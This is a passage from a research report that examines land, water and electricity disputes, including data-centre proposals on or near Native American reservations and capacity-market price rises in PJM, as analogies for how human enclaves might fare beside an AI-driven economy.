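Demand for minerals does not explain the timing very well. Democratic presidents created or enlarged the monuments, and a Republican president shrank them twice, the first time years before the recent surge in AI's demand for power. Grand Staircase-Escalante also had large coal deposits from the start, and Clinton created the monument partly to stop companies from developing them, so it was never a low-value reserve. The orders are better evidence that a protection can be easy to remove when it rests on one official's decision.

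The courts have not settled whether a president can shrink a monument. In June, before the new orders, a court allowed a challenge to the original designations to go ahead (Cohen 2026, *Court rules that challenge to Utah national monuments can continue*). In October, a federal judge reopened lawsuits against the 2017 reductions and required the government to give 48 hours' notice before anyone disturbs the ground on the excluded land (KSL, *Judge reopens lawsuits challenging cuts of Bears Ears, Grand Staircase-Escalante*). On 18 November, five tribes filed two more lawsuits, and their lawyers argue that only Congress can revoke a monument (Abourezk 2026, *Tribes sue Trump administration over efforts to shrink Utah national monuments*).

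### Oil near national borders

An enclave that was a whole state would have no such court to go to. The closest large dataset for its situation comes from a study of conflict over oil by Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2015). *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars* covers pairs of neighbouring countries after the Second World War and measures how far each country's oilfields were from the other's territory.

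When only one country in a pair had oil, and the oil was very close to the border, armed conflict was roughly three to four times as likely as when neither had any. When the oil was far from the border, the risk was about the same as with no oil at all. When both countries had oil, conflict was more likely if one country's fields were much closer to the border than the other's.

This fits the conflict models. Oil near a border is easier to capture because an army does not have to cross and hold the rest of the country. For a state-sized enclave, the location of an asset could therefore matter as much as its value. But everything in a small enclave is close to the border. In a roughly square enclave of 2,000 square kilometres, no point would be more than about 22 kilometres from it.

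The main weakness of this evidence is that most armed disputes between states since 1945 have fallen well short of war, and very few have moved a border, so the study is better at showing where fighting is likely than how often a country loses its oil. Governments may also avoid exploring for oil near a hostile neighbour, which would leave some deposits out of the data.

### Was poor land spared or left over?

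Evidence from North America suggests that low land value did not protect most tribes from losing their original territories. The US federal government owns about 640 million acres, more than eleven times what it holds in trust for tribes, and much of the federal land is dry or mountainous land that homesteaders never claimed. If settlers and the government had taken only good farmland, tribes would still hold most of the deserts and mountains. The tribes who consider Bears Ears their ancestral home lost it even though few settlers wanted to farm there.

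Low value seems to have protected land more once the reservations existed. The allotment data suggest that officials concentrated on reservations with good farmland and put less pressure on the rest. Joppa and Pfaff's matched comparison also supports the claim that people use unattractive land less, at least while it stays unattractive. Poor land was often what remained after large seizures, but its new holders then had a better chance of keeping it than they would have had with good land.

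Researchers could better tell whether outsiders spared poor land or moved tribes onto it if they had a list of every territory at an early date, what outsiders thought each was worth at the time and what later happened to it. Farrell and colleagues have built much of such a list. The idea that outsiders spared poor land would gain support if tribes there kept a larger share of their original land than tribes on good land did, but not if they lost nearly as much and then received different poor land. Dates would also help show whether low value protected the land or only delayed its loss, because outsiders may have stopped after taking the good land or moved on to the poor land a few decades later.

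Price changes would provide another test. Researchers could compare reserves or Indigenous territories that looked equally poor when governments set them aside, but only some of which turned out to contain lithium. They would have to judge the land by what was known when the boundary was drawn, because a modern mineral map would wrongly suggest that officials had knowingly given away the deposits.

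### How far this history applies to AI systems

Settlers in North America mostly wanted the land rather than the labour of the people already living there. They are therefore a closer match for an AI-driven economy than an empire that depended on taxing peasants would be, so the settler record deserves more weight than most colonial history. But it provides only a few independent cases, because the allotment study and Farrell and colleagues' data cover the same country, whose governments had similar laws and aims.

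Land that was poor for settlers could be good for AI infrastructure. A hot, dry plain that is useless for wheat may be excellent for solar panels, so the lower rainfall on today's tribal lands may do less to keep developers away. Steep slopes would still discourage solar developers. Distance from cities would also help protect land for now, because developers of the largest American data centres have nearly always built near cities, although they are now proposing some on reservations.

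Settlers' demand for land may also have had a limit that would not apply to machines. A family with 160 acres had about as much land as it could farm, and once enough families had farms, there was less reason to take bad land. An AI-driven economy could keep adding solar panels after the best sites were full, and each addition would make the best remaining land more attractive. Reservations with poor soil may have escaped the worst of allotment partly because settlers stopped coming before they needed that land.

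Political changes have sometimes given people land or protections back. The United States stopped allotment in 1934, and Biden restored the Utah monuments in 2021 after winning the presidency. An enclave beside AI systems that nobody could vote out or replace might never recover what it lost, even if its land was no more valuable than a reservation's.

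## Case reports of data-centre developers on Native American reservations

Reservations are the closest thing today to human enclaves, because their people govern themselves and the United States has guaranteed them the land. In 2025 and 2026, companies that build AI data centres approached several Native American nations or made plans for land next to their reservations. Humans run these companies, so the cases show which resources people want for AI infrastructure, but not how AI systems would treat an owner who refused.

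This pressure began while data centres still used only a small share of the world's electricity and land. Developers wanted particular sites and wanted them soon.

So far, the outcome has depended mostly on who controlled the site. The Muscogee and Seminole nations could refuse. Near the Navajo and Tonawanda Seneca nations, and inside the Osage reservation, other governments could approve most of what the developer needed.

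### Nations that could refuse

In August 2025, citizens of the Muscogee (Creek) Nation in Oklahoma began hearing rumours of an AI data centre on their reservation. Mother Jones reports that the proposed site was Looped Square Ranch, where the nation raises cattle, processes meat and lets citizens hunt, fish and gather food. The ranch covers 5,570 acres (about 23 square kilometres), enough for at least five 1-gigawatt campuses. The nation's executive branch proposed a law to rezone the ranch for industry.

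The terms on offer are harder to describe, because the executive branch had signed non-disclosure agreements. Its officials could not discuss the details even with the National Council, the legislature that had to vote on the rezoning. Meanwhile, two citizens spent months holding town halls across the 11-county reservation. One recalled council members saying they had never had so many calls about anything.

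The council rejected the measure in November 2025, according to *Data Centers in Indian Country*, a survey on the Indigenous law blog Turtle Talk. Dode Barnett, a council member, voted no partly because of the secrecy, and has since drafted a law that would bar certain officials from signing NDAs. The case resembles the earlier example of a leader who could sign away a valuable asset alone, except that the officials who negotiated in private here needed the consent of a legislature that answered to angry voters.

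The Seminole Nation of Oklahoma refused at an earlier stage. On 25 February 2026, its General Council published the agenda for a 7 March meeting, which included a proposal to sign an NDA with a data-centre startup. KGOU's *As data centers eye Oklahoma, tribes weigh the costs* reports that Chebon Kernell, a council member, then helped to organise an emergency town hall, where he says citizens were almost unanimously opposed to data centres. He wrote a resolution to ban them, and another member suggested making it an indefinite moratorium. All 24 members present, out of 28, voted for the moratorium.

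An NDA usually comes before detailed talks, so the council was not voting on a site or a price. The moratorium also forbids inquiries and discussions about data centres of any size. This makes it harder for a developer to win over a few leaders in private, but it also keeps the nation from finding out what its land might be worth to a developer.

Ironcloud (2026) points out in *As Data Centers Sidestep Tribal Consultations, Tribal Nations Are Fighting Back* that Oklahoma's governor, Kevin Stitt, has spent years fighting tribal sovereignty in federal court. But the Seminole were not alone in the state. Tulsa and Oklahoma City later adopted temporary moratoriums of their own, and KGOU reports that most Americans view data centres unfavourably. The tribal refusals partly reflect this wider backlash, so they are weaker evidence that self-governing nations are unusually good at resisting developers.

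### Other bans, and how far they reach

More nations followed in the summer and autumn of 2026. The Kickapoo Tribe of Oklahoma's Business Committee declared its opposition in July. *Nevada tribes and the fight against data centers* (Fulwider, 2026) reports that the Pyramid Lake Paiute Tribe in Nevada passed a permanent moratorium on 21 August. The Fort Peck Tribes in Montana barred their officials from projects involving data-centre developers.

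The Cherokee Nation set up a task force in February to study data centres, and the task force published its report on 5 August. The tribe then banned hyperscale data centres, the very large kind that AI companies use, on land it owns or the federal government holds in trust. TechRadar's *Cherokee Nation joins list of tribes banning data centers on tribal lands* lists water, energy, noise and the protection of cultural resources as the concerns. The ban does not cover most of the reservation, because most of the land there belongs to other owners.

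The Northern Cheyenne Tribe in Montana owns nearly all the land on its reservation. On 6 October its council voted 8–0 to ban data centres there. Truthout's *Data Center Near Yellowstone River Would Cause “Irreparable Harm,” Native Activist Says* quotes council member Melissa Lonebear, who thinks this unified ownership makes the tribe a target because developers want large unbroken sites. It also let the council close the whole reservation to data centres with one vote. Where allotment split a reservation among thousands of heirs and outside buyers, it is harder both for a developer to assemble a site and for the tribe to keep data centres out.

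No data-centre project was active on Northern Cheyenne land when the council passed the ban, so the tribe gave up no existing offer. Buffalo's Fire's *Data center developments banned by Northern Cheyenne Tribal Council* (2026) also reports that a similar proposal stalled in 2025 after the tribe ousted its council. A future council could presumably lift the ban as easily as this one passed it.

Matthew Fletcher, a law professor at the University of Michigan, told Truthout that tribes can enforce such bans on tribal land. Tribes probably cannot enforce them against a data centre outside the reservation, even one that affects the reservation's water, unless they can show a very significant threat to their waters, their enterprises or their citizens' health.

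### Google's project inside the Osage reservation

In February 2026, the city of Sand Springs, Oklahoma, approved an 827-acre Google data centre called Project Spring. The site is inside the Osage reservation, but the Osage Nation does not control its surface. Congress divided the reservation's surface into private plots in 1906 and left the minerals underneath in common ownership. The elected Osage Minerals Council manages the mineral estate, which now covers 1.47 million acres.

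Google wants a minerals lease from that council so that it can use the rock under the site in its earthworks. An earlier developer, a wind-farm company, built without such a lease. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the company had mined Osage minerals when it crushed rock for its turbine foundations, and in 2023 a judge ordered the company to take the turbines down.

KGOU reports that a managing partner at White Rose Partners, which is developing the project with Google, told the minerals council that it would create 1,000 full-time jobs. Google says it will cool the site with air and use water only for domestic purposes, but it has asked for the option to cool with water later. The managing partner could not tell the council exactly what the facility would do, and Google did not say whether it would train AI there.

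The Osage leaders quoted by KGOU disagree about how to respond to Google's project. Geoffrey Standing Bear, the outgoing principal chief and a newly elected member of the minerals council, said Google had given him "a nice booklet" but not the science he needed. Chuck Tillman, another new member, wants to protect the nation's water and find out what a company as rich as Google would pay. In August, Turtle Talk still described the nation as debating the project, which Google plans to start building in 2027.

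The council has some bargaining power, but it is limited. If the council refuses, Google might redesign the foundations to disturb less rock, or build elsewhere. The council cannot charge for the sunlight, the grid connection or the surface, which are much more useful to a data centre than gravel.

### The plan at Page, beside the Navajo Nation

Page is a small city in northern Arizona, next to the Navajo reservation. In October 2025 its council voted 5–2 to sell 500 acres of city land to Huntley LLC for $7 million, according to ABC15, a Phoenix television station. According to the sale documents, Huntley wants to build a 1-gigawatt data centre. Roland Murphy, who writes for a construction trade publication, traces Huntley to Hollybrook, a British property developer.

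Emails between the city and Moran (2025), a director at Hollybrook, show how such an approach works from the inside. In January 2025 they negotiated an NDA, and Moran wrote that "we obviously don't want any publicity" while it lasted. In March he told the city manager that the company had "a solution for power" and that its priority was to secure the land. In May he sent the vice mayor a draft agreement that predicted:

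- $1.5 billion of construction for every 100 megawatts supplied to the site
- an electricity contract worth $200 million a year
- 300 to 500 skilled jobs on site, and another 500 to 1,000 in related businesses
- 100 homes for the city, which Huntley would build without profit if it sold on the land or the development rights

That last promise suggests that Huntley was considering a resale, so the city and its Navajo neighbours could end up dealing with a company neither has met. The final sale terms were more demanding in one respect, since they require Huntley to find its own water and power and use closed-loop cooling, according to Gigafact's *Did the Page City Council approve the sale of 500 acres* (2025).

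Moran repeatedly mentioned competing sites. On 8 October he warned the mayor that the city needed to make progress in the next week or so, and the council approved the sale two weeks later. The competing sites may have been real, since flat land is common in the American West, but he had good reason to mention them either way.

The Salt Lake Tribune's *Navajo Nation leaders oppose data center in Page, Arizona* (2026) describes a $10 billion project. The land therefore accounts for less than 0.1% of the cost. Huntley could have paid ten times as much for it and raised the total by only 0.6%. Even for a project this large, Page could have got that price only if Huntley had no comparable site to turn to.

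Four hundred residents signed a petition to force a public vote, KNAU's *Page clerk throws out citizen challenge to data center land sale* (2025) reports. According to the City of Page's *REFERENDUM PETITION ON ORDINANCE 744-25 FOUND INELIGIBLE UNDER ARIZONA LAW*, the clerk rejected it because 39 of the 41 sheets did not have the correct serial number on the back, the other two had a wrong one, and the organisers had not attached the text of the ordinance. The clerk therefore never checked the signatures.

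The LeChee Chapter, a local government within the Navajo Nation, borders the site. Its members voted unanimously in February 2026 to oppose the sale, mostly because they feared for their water during a drought. They had no vote on the city's land, so their resolution could not block the sale. The project still needs rezoning, which gives the residents and the chapter another chance to object. *Developers eye Native nations, tribal communities for data centers* (Fitzgerald, September 2026) described the opposition as continuing and gave no sign that construction had begun.

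### The project beside the Tonawanda Seneca Nation

The Tonawanda Seneca Nation's reservation in western New York borders a 1,250-acre industrial park called STAMP. The county's economic development agency is developing the park, and Stream U.S. Data Centers wants to build a data centre there. Stream is not asking the nation for land. The nation is concerned about the Big Woods, an old forest beside the park where its citizens hunt, fish and gather medicines.

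Stream first planned a 250-megawatt data centre. Native News Online put public support for it at $472 million. In July 2025 the nation and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued the agency, Stream and the local town. According to Investigative Post's *Lawsuit seeks environmental review of STAMP data center* (2025), they argued the agency had not properly reviewed the environmental effects.

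The agency withdrew its approvals in September. Chief Roger Hill called this "a huge win", but the agency's president told WXXI News (2025) that the reason was that Stream now wanted a larger part of the park. A new proposal soon followed. The nation says in a statement, *Stop the STAMP Data Center on Seneca Land* (Global Justice Ecology Project, 2026), that the new complex would be more than twice the size of the original and closer to the Big Woods.

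| | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 250 megawatts | 500 megawatts |
| Public support, received or requested | $472 million | $1.46 billion |

The second plan's power figure comes from Orleans Hub's *Allies of Tonawanda Seneca Nation strongly oppose ‘monstrous data center’*, and the $1.46 billion in requested tax relief comes from NY Renews, a coalition campaigning against the project. The two amounts of public support may not cover the same things. Officials originally reviewed the whole park assuming it would use up to 185 megawatts, according to a memo (2026) for the Town of Alabama, where the park is.

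Stream seems to want a grid connection most. It agreed to buy land in the park from Plug Power, a hydrogen company that had given up on building a plant there. Martin (2026), in *Plug Power Sells New York Green Hydrogen Site to Data Center Developer*, reported that the deal included a 450-megawatt substation. By July the price was $142 million, about 20 times what Huntley agreed to pay for 500 acres of desert without power or water. The sites differ in other ways too, but the price gap fits the earlier ranking of resources, in which spare grid capacity is much harder to replace than land.

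On 14 July 2026, New York's governor paused construction of large data centres for up to a year. Plug Power still intends to sell, and WSHU's *Plug Power sells land to Stream Data Centers* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the new deadline for closing the deal. Stream may therefore have to pay for the land while the pause is in force. The nation said in a statement on 11 November that no votes had gone in the project's favour and that the threat remained.

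The nation also has the 1794 Treaty of Canandaigua, which guarantees the "free use and enjoyment" of its lands, and it argues that building STAMP at all violates the treaty. Yet the 2025 lawsuit challenged the approvals under New York's environmental review law, which was made by outsiders and can be amended by the state legislature. The lawsuit raised the project's cost and delayed it, but the project doubled in size during the delay.

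### Nations that want data centres

Some nations already run data centres. Turtle Talk lists four that have built one or are planning to.

| Nation | Data centre | Ownership and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Forest County Potawatomi Community | Commercial facility in Milwaukee, opened in 2013 for $33 million | On trust land and wholly owned by the tribe |
| Navajo Nation | Facility at Shiprock, New Mexico | The tribal utility runs it and serves Navajo and outside customers |
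| Hoopa Valley Tribe | Hub of the tribe's broadband network, opened in July 2026 | Owned by the tribe |
| Colusa Indian Community | Planned AI and energy campus in northern California | Partnership between the tribe's energy company and Strata Expanse |

Only the Colusa project is meant for AI. The others provide ordinary computing and internet services, so they offer little evidence of how a tribal nation would fare beside a gigawatt of AI servers. In all of them, including Colusa, the tribe has kept the land and gone into the business itself.

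Colusa Indian Energy plans to expand its own generating capacity to more than 100 megawatts within 18 months. At the $50 per megawatt-hour used earlier, 100 megawatts running all year would bring in about $44 million before fuel and equipment costs. What remained after those costs could easily exceed what a small tribe would earn by renting out a few square kilometres. The tribe also keeps control of the supply, so a partner that broke the agreement would have to find power elsewhere.

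The federal government encourages such deals. The Department of Energy's Office of Indian Energy offers tribes technical, financial and legal help with data centres, including site evaluations. Its director, Eric Mahroum, told Fitzgerald that data centres can bring jobs and economic opportunities, but warned of "a lot of bad players that want to take advantage of the tribes". Mother Jones describes an article in which researchers at the Colorado School of Mines, two of them Indigenous, see an opportunity in tribes' large land bases, water rights and sovereignty.

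Tribes may also agree to data centres because they need the promised development. Krystal Two Bulls, who leads Honor the Earth, a national group that campaigns against data centres on Native land, told Mother Jones that this is why tribes with a lot of land are open to it. The Crow Tribe, which neighbours the Northern Cheyenne, has taken no official position and will still hear proposals, according to one of its members. Two Bulls also thinks developers see poorer tribes as easy targets because they cannot afford long lawsuits. If she is right, poverty makes an enclave more likely to accept a bad offer and less able to fight one in court.

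### Self-government as something outsiders want

Ashley Leitka of Honor the Earth told Fitzgerald that some companies see tribal land as a regulatory dream because tribes are exempt from many state and local laws. She said companies hope tribes will be more lenient as cities tighten their rules. Two Bulls adds that many nations have no legal code or agency to regulate utilities, and that developers are hurrying to start before the nations create them. *AI's data-centre land rush reaches Native reservations* (Stan, 2026) also mentions tax advantages.

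These claims are plausible, but most of them come from opponents of the projects. A developer that chose a reservation to avoid regulation would be unlikely to say so publicly. Moran's emails do confirm that speed matters a great deal to at least one developer. In January, the US Department of the Interior also said that data-centre companies were looking to build fast, and recommended that tribes work with them.

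A dispute over a petrol station shows how strong the exemption can be. The Seneca Nation, which has a separate government from the Tonawanda Seneca Nation, is building the station on land it owns in Buffalo, New York. The land has "restricted fee" status, which exempts it from state and local jurisdiction. The city asked a court to stop construction, citing its zoning plans and possible pollution. BTPM's *Judge rejects City of Buffalo's request to halt Seneca Nation gas station* (2026) reports that the judge found these concerns reasonable but ruled that the city had no jurisdiction.

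The Seneca Nation also holds more than 200 acres on nearby Grand Island, where two developers wanted to build an Amazon warehouse. Local residents and officials objected, the project stalled, and the developers transferred the land to the nation for $1, describing it as a gift. The nation's president, J. Conrad Seneca, said afterwards that he might "get some calls" from people interested in development. Nobody has proposed a data centre there, but a company that had failed to get permission elsewhere might have reason to try again on the nation's land.

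Using the exemption can put it at risk. Buffalo had 30 days in 2023 to object to the status of the petrol-station land but did not. It went to court only in 2026, after construction had started. WXXI News' *New York State, like Buffalo, sues to strip Seneca sovereignty* (2026) reports that the state has now sued over both that parcel and the one on Grand Island. Outsiders challenged the legal status of the idle land only when the nation began to use it, much as they might contest the rights to a mineral that had become valuable.

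Oklahoma has already limited tribes' exemption from state water rules. Federal law allows some tribes to run their own water-quality programmes, as states do, but a provision that Congress passed in 2005 lets Oklahoma veto this. The state's environmental department currently has jurisdiction over water regulation, and only the Pawnee Nation, which qualified a year before the provision passed, can set its own water standards in the state. The Project Spring website cites the state's authority over groundwater, so Google's project on the Osage reservation will be subject to state water rules. The exemption can also be narrower for an outside company than for the tribe. In 1989, for example, the US Supreme Court let New Mexico tax an oil company for oil and gas it produced on a reservation.

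Other governments' decisions also change what the exemption is worth. If every county around an enclave bans data centres, permission to build inside it becomes more valuable. New York's pause and the moratoriums in Tulsa and Oklahoma City could have this effect. An enclave might then charge more for access, but more developers would approach it, and more neighbours would resent it for letting them in.

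Self-government therefore both protects an enclave and attracts developers to it. The Muscogee council could reject a project because it had jurisdiction over the ranch, and that jurisdiction was probably part of the ranch's appeal. A tribe could reduce the attraction and keep the protection by passing strict utility and land-use rules before any developer arrives, so that a company exempt from the state's rules would still have to follow the tribe's.

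### The count of 106 proposals

Honor the Earth has counted at least 106 proposed data centres on or near Native lands. Journalists often repeat the figure, but it comes from a campaign group whose map relies on crowdsourced information and includes projects up to 30 miles from Indigenous land. A circle of that radius covers about 2,800 square miles (7,300 square kilometres). With hundreds of reservations in the country, many data centres would be within 30 miles of one even if developers took no interest in tribal land.

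Reports that do not rely on Honor the Earth support individual cases. KSL's *Paiute Tribe opposes Iron County's proposed zoning changes near tribal lands*, for instance, describes the Paiute Indian Tribe of Utah's objection to new county zoning that could allow a large data centre near its trust land. The tribe also says that planners removed a requirement to consult it. But a handful of confirmed projects is not enough to verify the total, because crowdsourcing could both miss projects and include some that will never go ahead.

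A more useful count would separate projects on land that a tribe controls, projects on other land inside a reservation and projects outside the boundary. It would also compare them with all data centres proposed in the United States. Without that comparison, we cannot tell from the 106 whether developers prefer tribal land, avoid it or choose sites without regard to it.

### Refusals that no determined government has tested

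So far, developers do not seem to have built on a tribe's land after its council rejected their proposals. That is encouraging, but the developers had plenty of alternatives, and the record covers only about two years in one country. The record also consists mostly of public fights, so it would miss a tribe that had quietly signed an NDA and was still negotiating. Press accounts therefore probably exaggerate how often tribes say no. Many accounts also rely on activists, who have better reasons to talk to journalists than developers do.

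The federal government has recommended data centres to tribes and offered to help with them, but in these cases it has not tried to impose one. Most of President Trump's executive orders do not apply to reservations, but Irene Whitekiller, the LeChee Chapter's president, told Fitzgerald that this could change. Congress has more power over reservations than a president does. The Supreme Court ruled in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) that Congress can override a treaty with an Indian nation. Congress could therefore override even a unanimous tribal vote if it decided it needed the site.

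## Case reports of pressure through shared rivers and power grids

A nation that can refuse every data centre on its own land may still share a river and a power grid with neighbours who welcome them. If the river shrinks or electricity becomes too expensive, its people could keep all their land and still be unable to live on it. Recent cases in the United States and Ireland show how this pressure works and who has the power to stop it.

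### The river that feeds Pyramid Lake

The reservation of the Pyramid Lake Paiute Tribe surrounds Pyramid Lake in Nevada, so the tribe controls the whole shore. It does not control the water, because the Truckee River flows from Lake Tahoe through Reno before it reaches the lake, and people upstream can draw on it first.

The tribe has lived with the effects of water diversion since the early 1900s, when Derby Dam began sending water from the Truckee to farms in the neighbouring Carson River watershed. KUNR's *Northern Nevada tribes speak out against data centers* reports that Winnemucca Lake, once 28 miles long and a national wildlife refuge, is now a dry lake bed as a result. Pyramid Lake survived, but its cui-ui are endangered and its Lahontan cutthroat trout are threatened. The cui-ui live nowhere else, and the tribe's traditional name means "cui-ui eaters". Both fish swim up the river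 to spawn, so they need enough water in the river as well as in the lake.

The new demand comes from the Tahoe Reno Industrial Center, a business park upstream in Storey County where Google, Switch and other companies have data centres. *Data Center Water and Electricity Consumption in Nevada* (Henzl and McKenna, 2026) lists 70 megawatts of data-centre capacity operating in the county, 475 under construction and about 5,500 planned. Most of any pressure on the river would therefore come from data centres that are not yet operating.

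The park's water district holds rights to more than 4 billion gallons (15 billion litres) a year, mostly groundwater and treated wastewater, according to Boise State Public Radio's *As AI data centers multiply across the Mountain West, so do fears* (2025). It can take up to 325 million gallons of this from the Truckee. That is far less than Derby Dam diverted, and about 0.2% of the very roughly 160 billion gallons the river carries into Nevada in an average year, though the share would be higher in a drought.

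That comparison leaves out some of the effect on the lake. If a city would otherwise return its treated wastewater to the river, evaporating that water in a cooling tower also reduces the river's flow, unless somebody replaces the water. Pumping groundwater can do the same where the aquifer feeds the river.

Water rights also don't show how much water the park's data centres consume, and there seems to be no public measurement of it. Google told Boise State Public Radio that its data centres near Reno use air cooling, while Microsoft, Switch and two other companies did not answer. Nevada Public Radio's *Data centers’ water use is hard to track* (2026) reports a study that found the same problem across the Mountain West.

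The best local figures come from the other end of the state. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Southern Nevada data centers used a ton of water in 2024* estimates that 23 sites used a total of 716 million gallons, nearly half of it at Google's site in Henderson. Even these figures are uncertain. The newspaper gives 352 million gallons for the Henderson site, but Henzl and McKenna give just over 630 acre-feet, or about 205 million gallons. One figure may count all the water delivered to the site and the other only the water it did not return.

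For the north there are only projections. Henzl and McKenna took 12 data-centre projects that a Nevada utility expects by 2033 and multiplied their electricity use by three different rates of water use:

| Water used for cooling | Annual total |
|---|---|
| 0.242 litres per kilowatt-hour | 6 billion litres |
| 0.465 litres per kilowatt-hour | 12 billion litres |
| 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour | 46 billion litres |

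These totals assume that companies complete all 12 projects. They also cover the whole state, although News From The States attributes the middle figure to the industrial park alone. The mistake is smaller than it sounds, because 96% of the projected electricity use is in the territory of the utility that serves northern Nevada.

Better data may come from a plant that the park's water district wants to build, which would treat wastewater and supply it to cooling systems. The Nevada Division of Environmental Protection's *Factsheet* describes a draft state permit that would require the district to meter the water it sends to each customer, including Google and Switch, and to report the flows every month. The meters would not measure any water that a data centre received from another source.

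### What the tribe's ban can reach

The tribal council's permanent moratorium of 21 August 2026 applies only to the reservation, which has no data centres, so it does not restrict the projects upstream.

The Water Over Data Alliance, an Indigenous-led group that a tribal member helped to start, wants a ban on data centres across the whole Truckee watershed and a requirement that every tribe there consent before one goes ahead. The tribe cannot impose either. Reno has stopped accepting data centre applications until 31 August 2027 or until it adopts adequate rules, according to the City of Reno's *Data Center Text Amendment and Moratorium*, but the industrial park is outside the city. Solis, in *Data center water, power needs strain rural communities*, reports that Nevada has no state or county-wide rules on where companies can build data centres.

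The tribe has gained more influence upstream through water law than it can through its ban. The tribe fought the park's plans to pump more groundwater, and in 2019 the state engineer refused the new rights because all the water at the proposed source was already allocated. That decision protected the lake regardless of how the water would have been used. But it depended on a state official and state law, and it left the district's existing rights in place.

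The shared power grid is a second possible source of pressure. Tribal chairman Steven Wadsworth told KUNR that in recent summers the power has usually gone off for a second or two at about five in the afternoon. Nobody has shown that data centres cause these cuts, which can have many causes. Wadsworth worries about what comes next. He says that if the data centres upstream use water for cooling, the tribe has none to spare, and if they use air instead, the local power lines cannot carry the extra electricity.

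In the next watershed, the Yerington Paiute and Walker River Paiute tribes oppose a planned 1-gigawatt data centre on 500 acres outside their reservations. Lyon County's commissioners approved zoning changes for it on 6 August. Yerington Paiute chairman Ginny Hatch said her people used to gather traditional foods in the area and were on good terms with the land's previous owners. They are losing access that they never legally owned, so a survey of the tribe's property would not record the loss. An enclave could depend in the same way on a neighbour's pasture, forest or road.

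### How an auction puts data centres on household bills

PJM Interconnection runs the power grid in all or part of 13 states in the eastern United States, plus Washington, D.C. It pays power-plant owners to promise that their plants will be available when demand peaks, and it buys these promises, called capacity, in an auction. The process works roughly like this:

1. PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year, normally three years ahead, and adds a reserve.
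2. Owners of power plants offer capacity at the lowest price they will accept.
3. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, until it has enough or reaches a price limit. All the accepted plants in an area generally get the price of the last one needed.
4. PJM charges the cost to utilities and other electricity suppliers, which pass much of it on to households and businesses.

Because one price applies to all the capacity, a small increase in expected demand can be very expensive. Suppose, in a made-up market, that plants offer 98 gigawatts of capacity at up to $50 per megawatt per day, and that the next 4 gigawatts cost $250. If the grid needs 97 gigawatts, customers pay $4.9 million a day. If new data centres raise the need to 100 gigawatts, customers pay $25 million a day. If everyone pays in proportion to use, the data centres pay 3% of the new bill, and everyone else pays five times as much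 as before.

Actual prices have risen even faster. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (State of New Jersey, 2026) reports that the capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $269.92 the next year, and has been above $300 since. The latest auction, in July 2026, set a price of $325 for 2028/29. PJM bought 138,318 megawatts in that auction, at a total cost of $16.4 billion for the year (PJM, 2026).

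A home that adds 2 kilowatts to peak demand would pay $21 a year for capacity at the 2024/25 price and $237 at the latest one, if its supplier passed on the whole cost. PJM points out that capacity is only a fraction of wholesale electricity costs, which are only part of a household's bill. Still, an extra $200 or so a year matters to a poor household, and an enclave that bought power in such a market would face the same increase even if it had no data centres on its land.

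PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much data centres add to auction costs by comparing each auction's result with what it would have been without data-centre demand. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for $6.3 billion of the July auction's total, or 38%. He puts the figure for the last four auctions at $29.4 billion, or 46%.

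Most of that money is for data centres that companies have not yet built. In the auction before the latest one, unbuilt data centres accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centres. If some of them never open, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed. A household in an enclave could become poorer because outsiders expected an AI boom, even if the boom happened elsewhere.

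The monitor's method probably cannot capture everything that would have been different without data centres. With lower prices, for example, some owners might have closed old power plants, which would have pushed prices partway back up. But Monitoring Analytics (2026) says a temporary price cap reduced the effect of data centres on the two auctions before the latest. PJM has disputed the monitor's alternative scenarios before, but over the auction's rules rather than data centres' share (PJM, 2024). PJM does not deny that data centres matter, and describes large ones as a continuing addition to its demand forecast (PJM, 2025).

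New Jersey's investigators also blame weak investment in new power plants. Investors do not know how many data centres will be built, and PJM keeps considering major changes to the market. So part of the high price comes from uncertainty and slow construction, and both problems could ease.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and other data-centre companies pledged at the White House on 4 March 2026 to protect consumers from price rises caused by data-centre demand. Bowring says they cannot keep that promise under PJM's current rules. The companies may intend to pay, but the existing auction has no way to charge them for the whole increase they cause. Bowring wants data centres to contract for their own power plants, or to buy capacity in a separate auction so that other customers don't pay for it.

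### Ireland's rising share

Ireland sets the rules for its own grid, so it is closer to an enclave that is a whole state. In 2025, data centres used 23% of its metered electricity, up from 5% in 2015, and homes used 28%, according to the Central Statistics Office.

Ireland's data centres account for about three-quarters of the growth in consumption over the decade. However, everyone else's consumption also rose, by 8%:

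| | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 1,240 gigawatt-hours | 7,663 gigawatt-hours |
| All other users | 23,360 gigawatt-hours | 25,324 gigawatt-hours |

So data centres took a larger share of a growing supply without reducing other people's use. This is much milder than the example near the start, in which people's electricity fell from 4 gigawatts to 2. We can't tell from the totals whether higher prices or a lack of grid connections stopped other users from consuming more.

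Ireland has controlled data centre growth mainly through connection rules. The grid operator largely stopped offering new connections to data centres around Dublin in the early 2020s. In December 2025, the energy regulator adopted a policy that lets new data centres connect if they have generators or storage, on site or nearby, that can match the grid capacity they request. After a transition period, they must also get at least 80% of their annual electricity from additional renewable projects in Ireland.

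These conditions require a new data centre to bring much of its own supply, which is close to what Bowring wants in PJM. They do less about the data centres Ireland has already connected, whose consumption rose by 10% in 2025 while other users' rose by 2%. An enclave could limit AI's share of its grid more easily before the first large customers signed their contracts.

### The pause in Texas

By August 2026, large customers had asked the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, for 474 gigawatts of power, more than five times the state's record demand. About 90% of the requests were for data centres. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection and a pause in approvals until the audit was complete. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that developers had to disclose their owners, funding, expected power and water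 use, and plans to limit effects on neighbours.

ERCOT put off its first group study of large projects and stopped approving the start of service for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. It continued some work on them, and the state's utility regulator let it keep processing projects during the audit.

National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the order might not apply in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or to data centres that generate all their own power off the grid. An off-grid data centre would leave more grid power for its neighbours but might still use their water and gas.

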